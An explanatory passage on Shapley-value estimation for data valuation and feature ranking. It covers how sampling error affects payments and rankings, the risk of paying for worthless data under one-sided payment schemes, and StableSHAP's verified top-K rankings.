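If payments are proportional to the estimates, a small error changes them by a small amount. Suppose ten participants with similar data share $100,000. An average error of 13%, as in the digits test, changes a typical payment of $10,000 by about $1,300, and an error of 6% changes it by about $600. With either error, a prize for the top three would go to nearly random winners. A bonus for the top tenth of 100,000 training points would also depend heavily on which random orders the program drew.

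If a buyer pays for positive estimates but does not charge for negative ones, random errors can also lead the buyer to pay for worthless data. In the machine game with 300 evaluations, D would receive about 0.14 on average under unbiased KernelSHAP and 0.06 under the original version, although D contributes nothing. Someone could exploit this by registering many worthless data sets. Permutation sampling gives null players exactly zero, but data that help in some coalitions and hurt equally in others would still earn money on average. With greedy active estimation, the buyer also has to correct the total.

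A moderate sample can be enough to rank a few features. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) divides the value of forecast-based decisions among eight groups of input features. With half the evaluations needed for exact values, KernelSHAP always found the most valuable group, and its ranking correlated with the exact one at τ = 0.946. A nearly exact ranking took about three quarters as long as the full calculation, so it saved little time.

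A ranking is safer to use if the program can also report when it cannot verify the order. Goldwasser and Hooker designed StableSHAP to do this. It tests whether the differences between the top features are significant, estimates how many more samples the unresolved comparisons need, and keeps sampling up to a fixed limit. It then returns either a ranking of the top K features that is correct with a chosen probability or a message that it could not verify one. If a user asked for the top two players in the machine game, StableSHAP would usually return the message, because B and C are tied for second place.
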